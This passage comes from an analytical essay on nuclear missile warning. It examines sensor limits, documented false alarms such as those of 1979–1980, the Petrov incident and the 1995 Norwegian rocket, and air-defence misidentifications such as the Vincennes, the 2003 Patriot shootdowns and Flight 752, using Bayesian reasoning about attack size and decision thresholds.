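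The types overlap geographically. The Pentagon contains the National Military Command Center, but a warhead aimed at it would also devastate Washington, so a more accurate track could not show whether the attacker was aiming at the command centre or the city. The pattern can also change as the attack develops, since the first missiles to arrive might be aimed at command centres while others bound for cities have not yet been launched.

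Combining many tracks can reduce random error. With 40 tracks, each with an independent standard error of 20 km, the standard error of the group's centre is only about 3 km. But if a misaligned radar shifts every prediction by 20 km in the same direction, combining the tracks doesn't remove the error, and an attack on a missile field could look like an attack on a nearby town.

Hamre and colleagues doubted that better sensors would solve the president's main problem, because more investment in warning would provide more information but no more time to decide. This is a serious objection to relying on late data for a launch decision. The objection is weaker if the president waits until after the attack, when a detailed record of the targets could still help to limit the response.

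### The missing payload

None of these sensors directly measures what a missile is carrying. Beaulieu and colleagues use infrared observations that each consist of a time, a brightness and two angles, along with the satellite's identity and position. Radars add distance, speed and the strength of the echo. Analysts can estimate some properties of the payload from these measurements, but they cannot establish whether it is nuclear.

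A payload's mass is its easiest property to estimate. Fetter calculates that China's DF-3 missile could carry two tonnes for 2,800 km or one tonne for 3,400 km. If analysts knew the missile type and could tell that it had burned all its fuel, they could estimate the payload's mass from the missile's burnout speed. But the same mass could be one large warhead, several small ones, a conventional explosive or an instrument package for a test.

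Air resistance slows light decoys more than warheads once they enter the atmosphere, which helps to tell them apart. The American Physical Society says this happens only in about the last ten seconds before a warhead explodes, far too late to affect a decision to launch on warning.

A warhead's yield is unknown until it detonates, so any earlier estimate of damage has to assume a yield. Two of North Korea's nuclear tests had estimated yields of 10 to 15 kilotons, and another had an estimated yield of 140 to 250 kilotons. Blast radius grows roughly with the cube root of yield, so a 200-kiloton warhead would devastate five to six times the area of a 15-kiloton one, even if both followed the same track.

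## False alarms and the argument from attack size

Officers have also used the apparent size of an attack to judge whether it is real. A country that starts a nuclear war faces retaliation from every weapon it fails to destroy, so a rational first strike would be large. By this argument, a warning that shows only a few missiles is probably false. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, became famous for reasoning this way during a false alarm in September 1983.

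The argument depends on how often real attacks would look small and how often false alarms do. No country has suffered a nuclear missile attack, so there are no data on real attacks, but a few false alarms are well documented.

| Date | Missiles shown | Cause | Other evidence | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | 1 | A radar tracked a falling rocket body | No second radar confirmed the track | The predicted impact time passed |
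| 9 November 1979 | About 1,400 | Simulated attack data reached live displays | Satellites and radars were working and detected nothing | Checks against direct sensor data |
| 3 June 1980 | 2, then 200, then 2,020 | A chip failed in a message processor | No sensor detected anything, and displays disagreed | Sensor data and NORAD's assessment |
| 6 June 1980 | 2,000 at one command post, 6 at another | The same fault | The same | NORAD's assessment, within minutes |
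| 26 September 1983 | 5 | Probably sunlight reflected from clouds | Ground radars detected nothing | Petrov's judgement, then the absence of explosions |
| 25 January 1995 | 1 | Norway launched a research rocket | The radar echo was genuine | The rocket's path led away from Russia |

In three of these six alarms the count stayed small, and in the other three it passed a thousand. Suppose that half of all false alarms look small, and that an analyst expects 1 in 20 real attacks to look small. By Bayes' rule, seeing only a few missiles multiplies the odds of a real attack by 0.05 / 0.5, or one tenth, which is moderate evidence of a false alarm. Seeing many multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9, which is hardly any evidence of an attack. If a working sensor that detects 99 percent of attacks detects nothing, the odds fall about a hundredfold, a larger change than either count produces.

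Six alarms are too few to establish the first of these figures, and the second is a guess about how attackers behave.

### A full-scale attack on the screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes what they showed as an unmistakable all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The warning appeared at all four main command posts. An officer who judged by size would have believed it, and the agreement between the command posts would have made it more convincing, even though they were all receiving the same data from NORAD's computers.

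In a memo to President Carter, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained how officers found the error. Odom (1979) passed the memo on to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. Officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute because they also received data directly from some of the sensors. The infrared satellites were working normally but had detected none of the launches on NORAD's display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars, which were also working, had detected none.

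The large count made this alarm easier to disprove. A single missile might pass through a gap in radar coverage, so the absence of radar detections is weak evidence against a report of one missile. It is much stronger evidence against a report of two hundred, because radar would be very unlikely to miss them all.

Accounts differ on how long the alarm lasted. Brown told Carter that officers had conclusively judged it false in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran on the live system for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to assess that no strategic attack was under way. The six- and eight-minute figures may have different end points, such as the conference's conclusion and NORAD's formal assessment. According to the heading of a National Security Archive web posting, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that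 an attack was under way. This contradicts both other accounts, and the heading is probably missing a "no".

The sources also conflict over the response. Wright says missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered the nuclear forces to a higher alert. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but the memo was top secret and reached the White House within two weeks, so it is probably the better source on this point. NORAD did launch about ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president.

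Many retellings, including Wright's, blame a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion because NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow moved to the regular warning display. In a letter held by the Archive, NORAD's commander told the head of the Air Force that investigators could not reproduce the failure after four months of tests. The commander could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

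Brown assured Carter that such an incident could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Less than four months later, test data again entered the live system, twice in two days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a computer at a new Pave Paws radar treated a simulated target as real on 5 March. The next day, a switch in the wrong position at a satellite ground station in Australia sent out test data as genuine. Generals were monitoring both tests, and NORAD had notified all users of the second one 72 hours ahead, so they recognised the errors immediately.

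### One missile off Oregon

The Mount Hebo alarm of 3 October 1979 is the opposite case, with a count of one. At four in the morning, the Pentagon's command centre put Odom on a conference call, which Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described to Brzezinski later that day. One of three West Coast radars had indicated that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. (Some later summaries have the launch there instead.)

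The rules required the duty officer to open a higher conference, called NUCFLASH, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but held off, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom does not give the size of the attack as a reason in his memo. The argument from size would have led to the right answer, but the officers reached it by waiting, which was easier with a single missile that seemed to be heading for the sea.

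Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left. The phrase probably meant that the sensor was working properly and had detected something, not that an attack was under way. A few weeks earlier, the PARCS radar had also reported a track with high confidence, and the track was accurate, but the object was space debris. The Joint Chiefs' documents list "system confidence" separately from NORAD's own assessment. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, all with NORAD's assessed confidence listed as "no".

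### Counts that kept changing

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. Hart and Goldwater report that a chip in the equipment that assembled the messages failed and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

The first sign came on 28 May 1980, when the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate command centre's showed 9,000 for about as long (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, memo from Brown to Carter, 1980). Nobody raised the alert, but NORAD began to investigate.

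In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) reconstructed the next alarm from sometimes inconsistent declassified documents. At about 2.25 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty controller sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, but at 2.31 it showed 2,020 ICBMs. At 2.37 the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

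An officer who judged by size alone would have dismissed the alarm at first and believed it eighteen seconds later, although nothing outside NORAD's equipment had changed. The last reading should have been the easiest to reject, since 220 nuclear explosions would have been obvious.

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD's own display had shown no missiles, because its data came by another route. NORAD had no way to see what it was sending to everyone else.

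Comparing displays exposed the false alarm in June 1980 because the fault arose after the computers had analysed the data and affected each outgoing message differently. The same check would have failed in November 1979, when the false data entered earlier and every display showed the same attack. Only checking against direct sensor data exposed both errors.

The alarm lasted 33 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer opened a missile display conference at 2.39 and upgraded it to a threat assessment conference at 2.49. Hart and Goldwater describe the upgrade as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, since NORAD had already assessed the information as false at 2.40. The upgrade also led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off.

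The fault returned on the afternoon of 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to reproduce it. The Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed six missiles, and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. An officer using the argument from size would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which display he saw. The bomber crews started their engines again and stayed on alert for 17 minutes, although NORAD had rejected the data within about four.

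The failed chip is probably the right explanation, but as Podvig points out, random 2s would not produce a 6 or a 9,000. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, according to the National Security Archive.

The Air Force changed its procedures as well as its equipment. A NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, records that the Strategic Air Command would now wait to raise its readiness until either NORAD reported medium or high confidence or direct sensor data arrived.

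### The call to Brzezinski

Robert Gates, then a White House aide and later Secretary of Defense, tells a well-known story about these alarms in his memoir. In his account, which the National Security Archive reprints, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates attributes the alarm to exercise tapes.

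The Archive's 2012 account dates Gates's story to 9 November 1979, and the exercise tapes in the story do suggest that date. The other details fit the alarm of 3 June 1980 better. That alarm began at 2.25 a.m., the reported number of missiles jumped from 200 to over 2,000, and Odom was listening to the conference, which he called "eerie" in a note the Archive quotes. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had said, and the story may merge the two events.

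This affects how dangerous each alarm appears. If Brzezinski was about to recommend retaliation in June, NORAD had been rejecting that alarm almost from the start. The story would show that an official close to the president could be working from a display that the warning centre already knew was wrong.

### What the inquiries concluded

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war in June 1980. In their view, the system as a whole had worked because people caught the machines' errors before anyone did anything irreversible. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, was less comfortable, and judged in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both judgments can be true, because an alert can alarm the other side without bringing a launch order any closer.

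Hart and Goldwater disagreed more directly with GAO about NORAD's computers. They complained that the government bought warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers, which guaranteed delays and obsolete equipment. GAO found no link between those rules and the false alarms, which it attributed to faulty procedures and inadequate software checks of outgoing messages. It traced the computer system's wider problems to divided management and to an order that NORAD use standard military computers unsuited to the job. NORAD set up a separate $16 million test centre to keep tests away from the live system.

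GAO's list of incidents contains errors. It includes 6 June 1980 among the threat assessment conferences, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that officers kept the alarm below that level. In one place GAO also blames the Mount Hebo radar for the March 1980 alarm, but real Soviet launches in the Kuriles caused it.

Both inquiries expected more false alarms. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether officers who were good at recognising bad data would recognise a real attack that came just after it. Brown shared this worry and told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause people to ignore a real alarm. After two false displays of about 2,000 missiles within a week, a third display would have been hard to believe, whatever its cause.

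### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one launch from the United States, and eventually five. Petrov was in command of the bunker south of Moscow that validated the satellites' warnings. The system had entered service only that year.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) offers a likely explanation. The satellite was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres up, and watched American missile fields at a grazing angle. Its designers had chosen this angle so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana could line up. High clouds then reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors. As different clouds caught the light, the system reported further launches.

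Petrov reportedly reasoned that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, not with just five missiles. He correctly concluded that the alarm was false, but by the reported explanation, the count of five depended on how many clouds caught the light. If fifty had, the same argument would have led him to conclude that the attack was real.

In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that he was also suspicious because the computer had rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that one could pass them all. But a well-designed system should also give a real attack its highest rating, so this is a weaker reason than the small number of missiles reported, unless real launches usually failed some of the checks.

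He also said that a group of operators watching the American missile forces had registered no missiles. The BBC calls them satellite radar operators, but it is unclear what data they were using. They cannot have been using the Soviet ground radars, which could not see Montana. If they were using data from the same satellite, their report was not an independent check.

The ground radars did matter, though later. Physics Today reports that Petrov trusted them more than the satellites and that they showed nothing unusual. Forden and colleagues put the radars' warning time at 15 minutes at most, compared with about 30 for the satellites, so even in a real attack the radars would have detected nothing for roughly the first half of a missile's flight. The small number of missiles reported was useful to Petrov because he had it before the radars could confirm or refute the warning.

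He reported a malfunction to army headquarters. He knew he had been right only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion, and he told the BBC that he had put the odds at 50-50. He may not have prevented a war, although the BBC describes retaliation as almost certain if he had confirmed the attack. Other officers and the political leadership would still have had to act on his report, and Soviet forces at the time were designed mainly to retaliate after an attack had landed.

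The Soviets responded by improving the arrangement of their sensors. Forden and colleagues write that from the following year a geostationary satellite apparently watched the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections. The system still checked one infrared sensor against another, but the new angle dealt with the error that had occurred.

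### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. On Russian radars it looked like the start of an American attack, according to the IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), and President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated his mobile nuclear command system. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm ended once it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

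Of these alarms, only this one and Mount Hebo began with a radar correctly detecting a real object. More radar data could show where the rocket was going, but only the missing notice could have identified it.

Analysts disagree about how close the danger was. The alarm reached the president, which none of the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 did, and a missile fired from the Norwegian Sea would have left only minutes for a decision. But activating the system put Yeltsin in contact with his commanders without ordering a launch, and Russia had little reason to expect an attack in 1995. The warning reached Yeltsin even though it involved only one missile. A single missile fired from that direction could have been meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack.

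### When a real attack would look small

That possibility weakens the argument's first premise. An attacker might explode one warhead high above the target country to disrupt its sensors and communications, and send the main force minutes later. Even a simultaneous attack might look small at first, if the satellites detected some missiles before others. An officer therefore needs to know how long the count has stayed low. A count that is still only five missiles after ten minutes is much better evidence of a false alarm than a count of five in the first thirty seconds, but waiting leaves less time to decide.

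A decapitating strike, aimed at leaders and command posts, could also involve only a few missiles. Soviet leaders feared one in 1983, when the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* reports that these missiles could hit hardened targets in the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes. But such a strike needs to arrive before the leaders can act. Five ICBMs from Montana would take about half an hour, which made them a poor way to carry one out, so Petrov's inference holds up better than this objection suggests. A count of five would be much less reassuring if the missiles came from a submarine near the coast.

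A small missile count is good evidence against an all-out attack, but it is not evidence that no missile is coming, because a missile launched by accident or without authority does not follow a strategy. An officer who confuses the two conclusions could dismiss a real warhead and fail to warn the people under it.

The first premise also does not fit a country with a small arsenal. Any attack by a state with 20 long-range missiles would look small by Cold War standards. If half of false alarms also look small, a low count would double the odds of an attack from that country instead of cutting them to a tenth.

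Large nuclear powers might choose a limited strike too, perhaps to frighten an opponent into backing down during a war. TIME noted in its obituary of Petrov that the United States and Russia were building smaller weapons whose use could be easier to justify. An enemy that knew officers dismissed small attacks might also begin with one.

All these cases raise the probability that a real attack would look small. If that probability were 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 20, a low count would only halve the odds of an attack. That would still be useful in peacetime, when the odds are already tiny, but would do little to offset the fears of a crisis.

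A better argument for restraint holds even if the warning is real. Launching early is meant to save the missiles in silos, and a few attacking missiles cannot destroy many of them. Wright counts 450 U.S. land-based missiles in 2015. Five attacking missiles with ten warheads each could destroy at most 50 of those, or 11 percent. Wright argues that even losing all 450 would leave hundreds of warheads on submarines at sea. An officer who sees five missiles can therefore recommend waiting without knowing whether they are real.

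The exception is an attack on the leaders, since a handful of warheads might kill everyone with the authority to respond. Launching airborne command posts reduces that risk without committing anyone to retaliation, but the other side may notice. After the alarms of June 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet duty officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, a US defence official could not assure them that this would not happen, and hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

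## When air defence systems gave a track the wrong label

Misclassification occurs when the crew or the software misidentifies a real object, even if the sensor tracks it accurately. In a false detection, the reported object does not exist. The 2,020 missiles on American displays in June 1980 were false detections, but the rocket body that the Mount Hebo radar reported as a missile in 1979 was real and misclassified.

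A second sensor usually exposes a false detection because it detects nothing there. If the object is real but has the wrong label, the second sensor will detect it too, and this may make people more confident in the wrong label.

Few mislabelled tracks have been documented in nuclear warning, so the best evidence comes from air defence, where crews have shot down airliners and friendly aircraft. These errors arose at five stages: sensing, association (attaching data to the right track), classification, display and decision.

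### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the seven minutes between takeoff and the missiles' impact.

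The airliner left 27 minutes late from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. Standing orders told crews to identify every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had a hostile label before anyone had examined its track.

An error in association led to a more specific label. Aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. The ship's identification supervisor set the equipment to listen for replies from the distance of Bandar Abbas. The setting did not follow the track automatically, and the supervisor left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered instead, helped by atmospheric conditions that carried radio signals unusually far. Intelligence reports had linked its code to Iranian F-14 fighters, and the supervisor announced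 the track as an F-14.

That code would have been excellent evidence if it had come from the aircraft being tracked, since Airbus had never delivered an airliner able to send it. Suppose airliners outnumbered F-14s ten to one among departures, every F-14 sent the code, and the ship wrongly attached the code to 1 in 20 airliners. Seeing the code would then multiply the odds of an F-14 by 20, from 1:10 to 2:1. An officer should take the resulting 67 percent chance of a fighter seriously, but it is far from certainty.

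The track's number also changed. Vincennes first gave the aircraft the number 4474. The frigate Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131, and the computer on Vincennes correctly matched the two tracks and adopted the frigate's number. About three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles to the south-east.

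In the last minute before firing, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The tapes show that it kept climbing until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Investigators have offered three explanations.

Fogarty's inquiry suggested that stress might have led the tactical information coordinator, calling out the reports, to unconsciously distort the data to fit an expected attack. In *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (1992), Nancy Roberts of the Naval Postgraduate School quotes a Navy medical team that found it "highly implausible" for five people at separate consoles to share one distortion. The quotation comes from a book by the ship's captain, Will Rogers, who had an interest in defending the crew. The five may also have influenced one another. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in endorsing the inquiry that it was unclear whether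 the coordinator's supporters had reached their conclusion independently.

The inquiry also suggested a simpler mistake, that the coordinator might have called out the aircraft's falling range and listeners might have taken it for altitude.

The third explanation is that somebody looked up the old track number. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) states as fact that Rogers asked about 4474 and received an accurate answer about the wrong aircraft, an American jet descending towards its carrier. Roberts credits the theory to a thesis by Kristen Dotterway and leaves the question open. A later study, *The Vicennes incident*, re-examined the unclassified data and warned that some questions might never be fully answered.

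The speeds support this theory. At about 0652, two minutes before the ship fired, one operator called up track 4474 for five seconds while the jet was flying at 448 knots. The ship's report after the engagement gave the supposed F-14 a speed of 445 knots, but the airliner had been flying at about 380. But a five-second look at one console could hardly have misled five people unless the operator passed the figures on. The inquiry ruled out a "crossover" because the data link never assigned the number 4131 to two aircraft at once, but a person could still have asked for an obsolete number.

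The crew's memories probably mix several sources. Some recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the inquiry matched to the falling airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

Whichever explanation is right, the correct altitude was available. The ship's large screens could not show it live, so officers had to read it from small displays on their consoles. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had one in front of him but did not check it. Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the computer's data, he might not have fired.

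Other people doubted the label or correctly judged that the aircraft was civilian. An officer on Vincennes stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. Two crew members on the frigate Sides judged that it was an airliner. They said they told the officer in charge, who did not recall hearing it. According to Cox, the frigate's captain also concluded that it was civilian but did not transmit this because he assumed that Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had a better picture.

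The regional commander approved the engagement on condition that the aircraft was warned first. He had no usable live data link, so he was relying on a description from Vincennes that he could not check.

Crowe argued that the F-14 label was not critical, because the crew would have treated an "assumed hostile" aircraft in much the same way. If he was right, the standing order did more harm than the misread code. The wrong description also persisted after the crew shot down the airliner. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first public account, which described a fast, diving aircraft outside its air corridor, with Fogarty's finding that it was slower, climbing and inside the corridor.

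### Patriot in Iraq

The crew of the Vincennes misread accurate data. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot missile system trusted an incorrect label from the computer.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, got no reply and fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

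The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) attributes the aircraft's misclassification as an anti-radiation missile partly to overly broad criteria. Programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them. The system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the air defence crew had waited to fire, because the Tornado's flight path was about to change.

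The missing reply had several causes. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio, which may be why it never received the codes.

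The lack of an IFF reply was weak evidence in these conditions, and the crew could easily have counted it twice. The software already used it to identify missiles. A crew that saw the missile symbol, queried the aircraft and got no reply might have taken this as confirmation, even though the lack of a reply had helped to produce the symbol.

In April, another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. The Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board (2005) confirmed the misclassification in a public summary, but its full report is classified. The summary leaves open whether the software misread the aircraft's own track or created a false missile track from other data, so the error could have begun in association or classification.

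Misclassification was rare per sortie but common among the targets that crews fired at. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot crews shot down two aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. The crews also engaged nine ballistic missiles, so two of their 11 targets, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft. When harmless objects greatly outnumber threats, many of the alarms from even a very accurate classifier will be false.

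The Defense Science Board blamed three weaknesses. The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and warships did not share and correlate tracks well, which left a battery "very much alone". Finally, Patriot was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust its software, which made sense for a heavy missile attack but not when many friendly aircraft were flying.

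The board recommended giving operators more control. This is not a general remedy, because the operators in the Vincennes case overrode correct data. More control helps if operators have time and a separate source to check the label against, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little of either.

### A misaligned radar near Tehran

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation.

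In its 2021 final report, Iran's Civil Aviation Organization traced the mistake to the unit's radar. The crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran's airport therefore seemed to be approaching the city from the south-west. The operator reported the target, but the message did not reach the coordination centre, and the operator fired without receiving an answer.

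With an error of this size, an aircraft 10 kilometres from the radar would appear about 16 kilometres from its true position, with its heading turned by the same 107 degrees. Its distance from the radar, speed and height would still be right. The track would look smooth and consistent, so the filter and gating tests used in tracking would not detect the error. Comparing the track with another radar's track or with civilian air traffic data would reveal it.

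This explanation fits the mistake, but it comes from the state whose forces fired. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, said the report contained no hard evidence, and Ukraine also rejected it.

### The Gettysburg and the losses of 2026

On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired at two Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Yemen's Houthi forces had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles. The crew of the first jet ejected before a missile destroyed it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

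TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes extensively from the Navy's investigation. The ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently, sometimes showing old data and sometimes not matching replies with tracks from the network that pools the ships' radar data. The data link that should have shown the positions of friendly aircraft was also unreliable. The cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had radar problems.

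All four of these ways of catching a mistake were impaired that night, although they looked separate. The crew on watch did not know that the IFF was not working, so they could attribute the lack of a friendly reply to the jets rather than to their own equipment. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, so a second ship might have made the same error.

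Gettysburg's crew were poorly prepared to compensate for these faults. They had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not helped plan that day's strike on the Houthis. Some of them ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Investigators concluded that the captain's decision was "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available. Fogarty had called Rogers's decision prudent based on what Rogers had heard from his crew.

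Friendly fire continued during the war with Iran in 2026. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that an American F-16 pilot ejected near the strait on 4 December because of what US Central Command, in a preliminary finding, called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton also reports that friendly fire brought down three F-15s early in the war. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* describes a pilot who was shot down in a Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident and again over Iran about a month later. Abraham, in *Iran war*, counts four American fighters lost to apparent friendly fire. None of these accounts establishes which stage failed.

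| Case | Wrong label | Where the error probably began | What let it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Attacking F-14 | Association: the crew attached another aircraft's code to the track | Display and decision: the large screens lacked altitude, and officers trusted spoken reports |
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | Classification: the criteria were too broad | Sensing and decision: IFF failed, and the crew had learned to fire quickly |
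| F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Association or classification | Decision: operation was largely automatic |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Hostile aircraft or missile | Sensing: the radar was misaligned | Decision: the operator fired without an answer |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Anti-ship cruise missile | Association: IFF replies did not reliably reach the tracks | Display and decision: the crew did not know IFF had failed |

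### How far the comparison with nuclear warning goes

The clearest parallel between air defence and nuclear warning is that real threats are rare. Patriot crews faced more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile they engaged. Nuclear warning centres have watched thousands of tests and space launches but never a nuclear missile attack, so even a lower misclassification rate than Patriot's would make most reports of an attack false.

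The time pressure is also similar. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, close to Lewis's estimate of two or three minutes for a president. But Rogers believed he could lose his ship if he waited, whereas a president who waited could still retaliate from submarines.

The comparison may be most useful for showing how people inherit labels from one another. The label "F-14" passed from one operator to the captain, the regional commander and eventually the public, without the uncertainty of the original reading. A NORAD assessment of "high confidence" could spread in the same way through a conference whose members have no sensor data of their own.

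Nuclear warning has more levels of review than air defence. A Patriot crew could fire in self-defence on its own judgement, whereas an American nuclear launch needs the president's order, normally after several commanders have conferred. The extra review does protect against error, but how much depends on what the reviewers can see. Seeking a superior's approval did not save Flight 655, because that commander had only the ship's account. In November 1979, officers outside NORAD recognised within minutes that the reported attack was false because they had direct sensor data.

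Air defence and missile warning also differ in their second source of evidence. Air defence crews supplemented radar with a transponder signal or a radio reply, and both of those need the target to cooperate. Silence could come from an enemy, a broken transponder or a busy pilot. Infrared satellites and warning radars need no cooperation, and an airliner could not produce both a rocket's plume and a ballistic path through space. Dual phenomenology therefore protects well against the mistakes in these cases, but it helps much less with a real but harmless rocket, such as the one launched from Norway in 1995.

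Higher stakes should change how much certainty a decision requires. If p is the probability that the threat is real, firing is the better choice only when:

p / (1 − p) > harm from firing wrongly / harm from holding fire wrongly

A captain who considers firing by mistake as harmful as failing to fire at a real attacker should fire when the probability of an attack is above 50 percent. If launching nuclear weapons by mistake would be 999 times as bad as failing to launch during a real attack, the threshold is 99.9 percent. An official who most feared that an attack would destroy the country's ability to respond would set it lower. The air defence cases therefore show how a wrong label can arise and spread, but they are little evidence of whether a president would act on one.

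Finally, armed forces use air defences far more often than nuclear weapons. The Patriot figures allow a rough estimate of the error rate, and the Vincennes tapes let investigators compare what people reported with what the computer recorded. But inquiries concentrate on disasters, so these cases over-represent failure and leave out the many times crews correctly held their fire. Nuclear warning crews also get regular practice at detecting and classifying real launches. But no president has ever had to decide whether to launch during an apparent attack, so there is no error rate for that decision.

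## Whether intent can be inferred from a launch

After correctly identifying a missile, officers still have to judge the attacker's intent, which covers five separate questions. Launch data help answer some of these questions much more than others.

| Question | What launch data can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the missile aimed? | An impact area that narrows during the flight | Which of several nearby sites is the target |
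| What does it carry? | The missile type, and perhaps the payload's mass | Whether the warhead is nuclear |
| Did the leadership authorise the launch? | Whether several launches were coordinated | Whether a single launch was an order, an accident or a rogue act |
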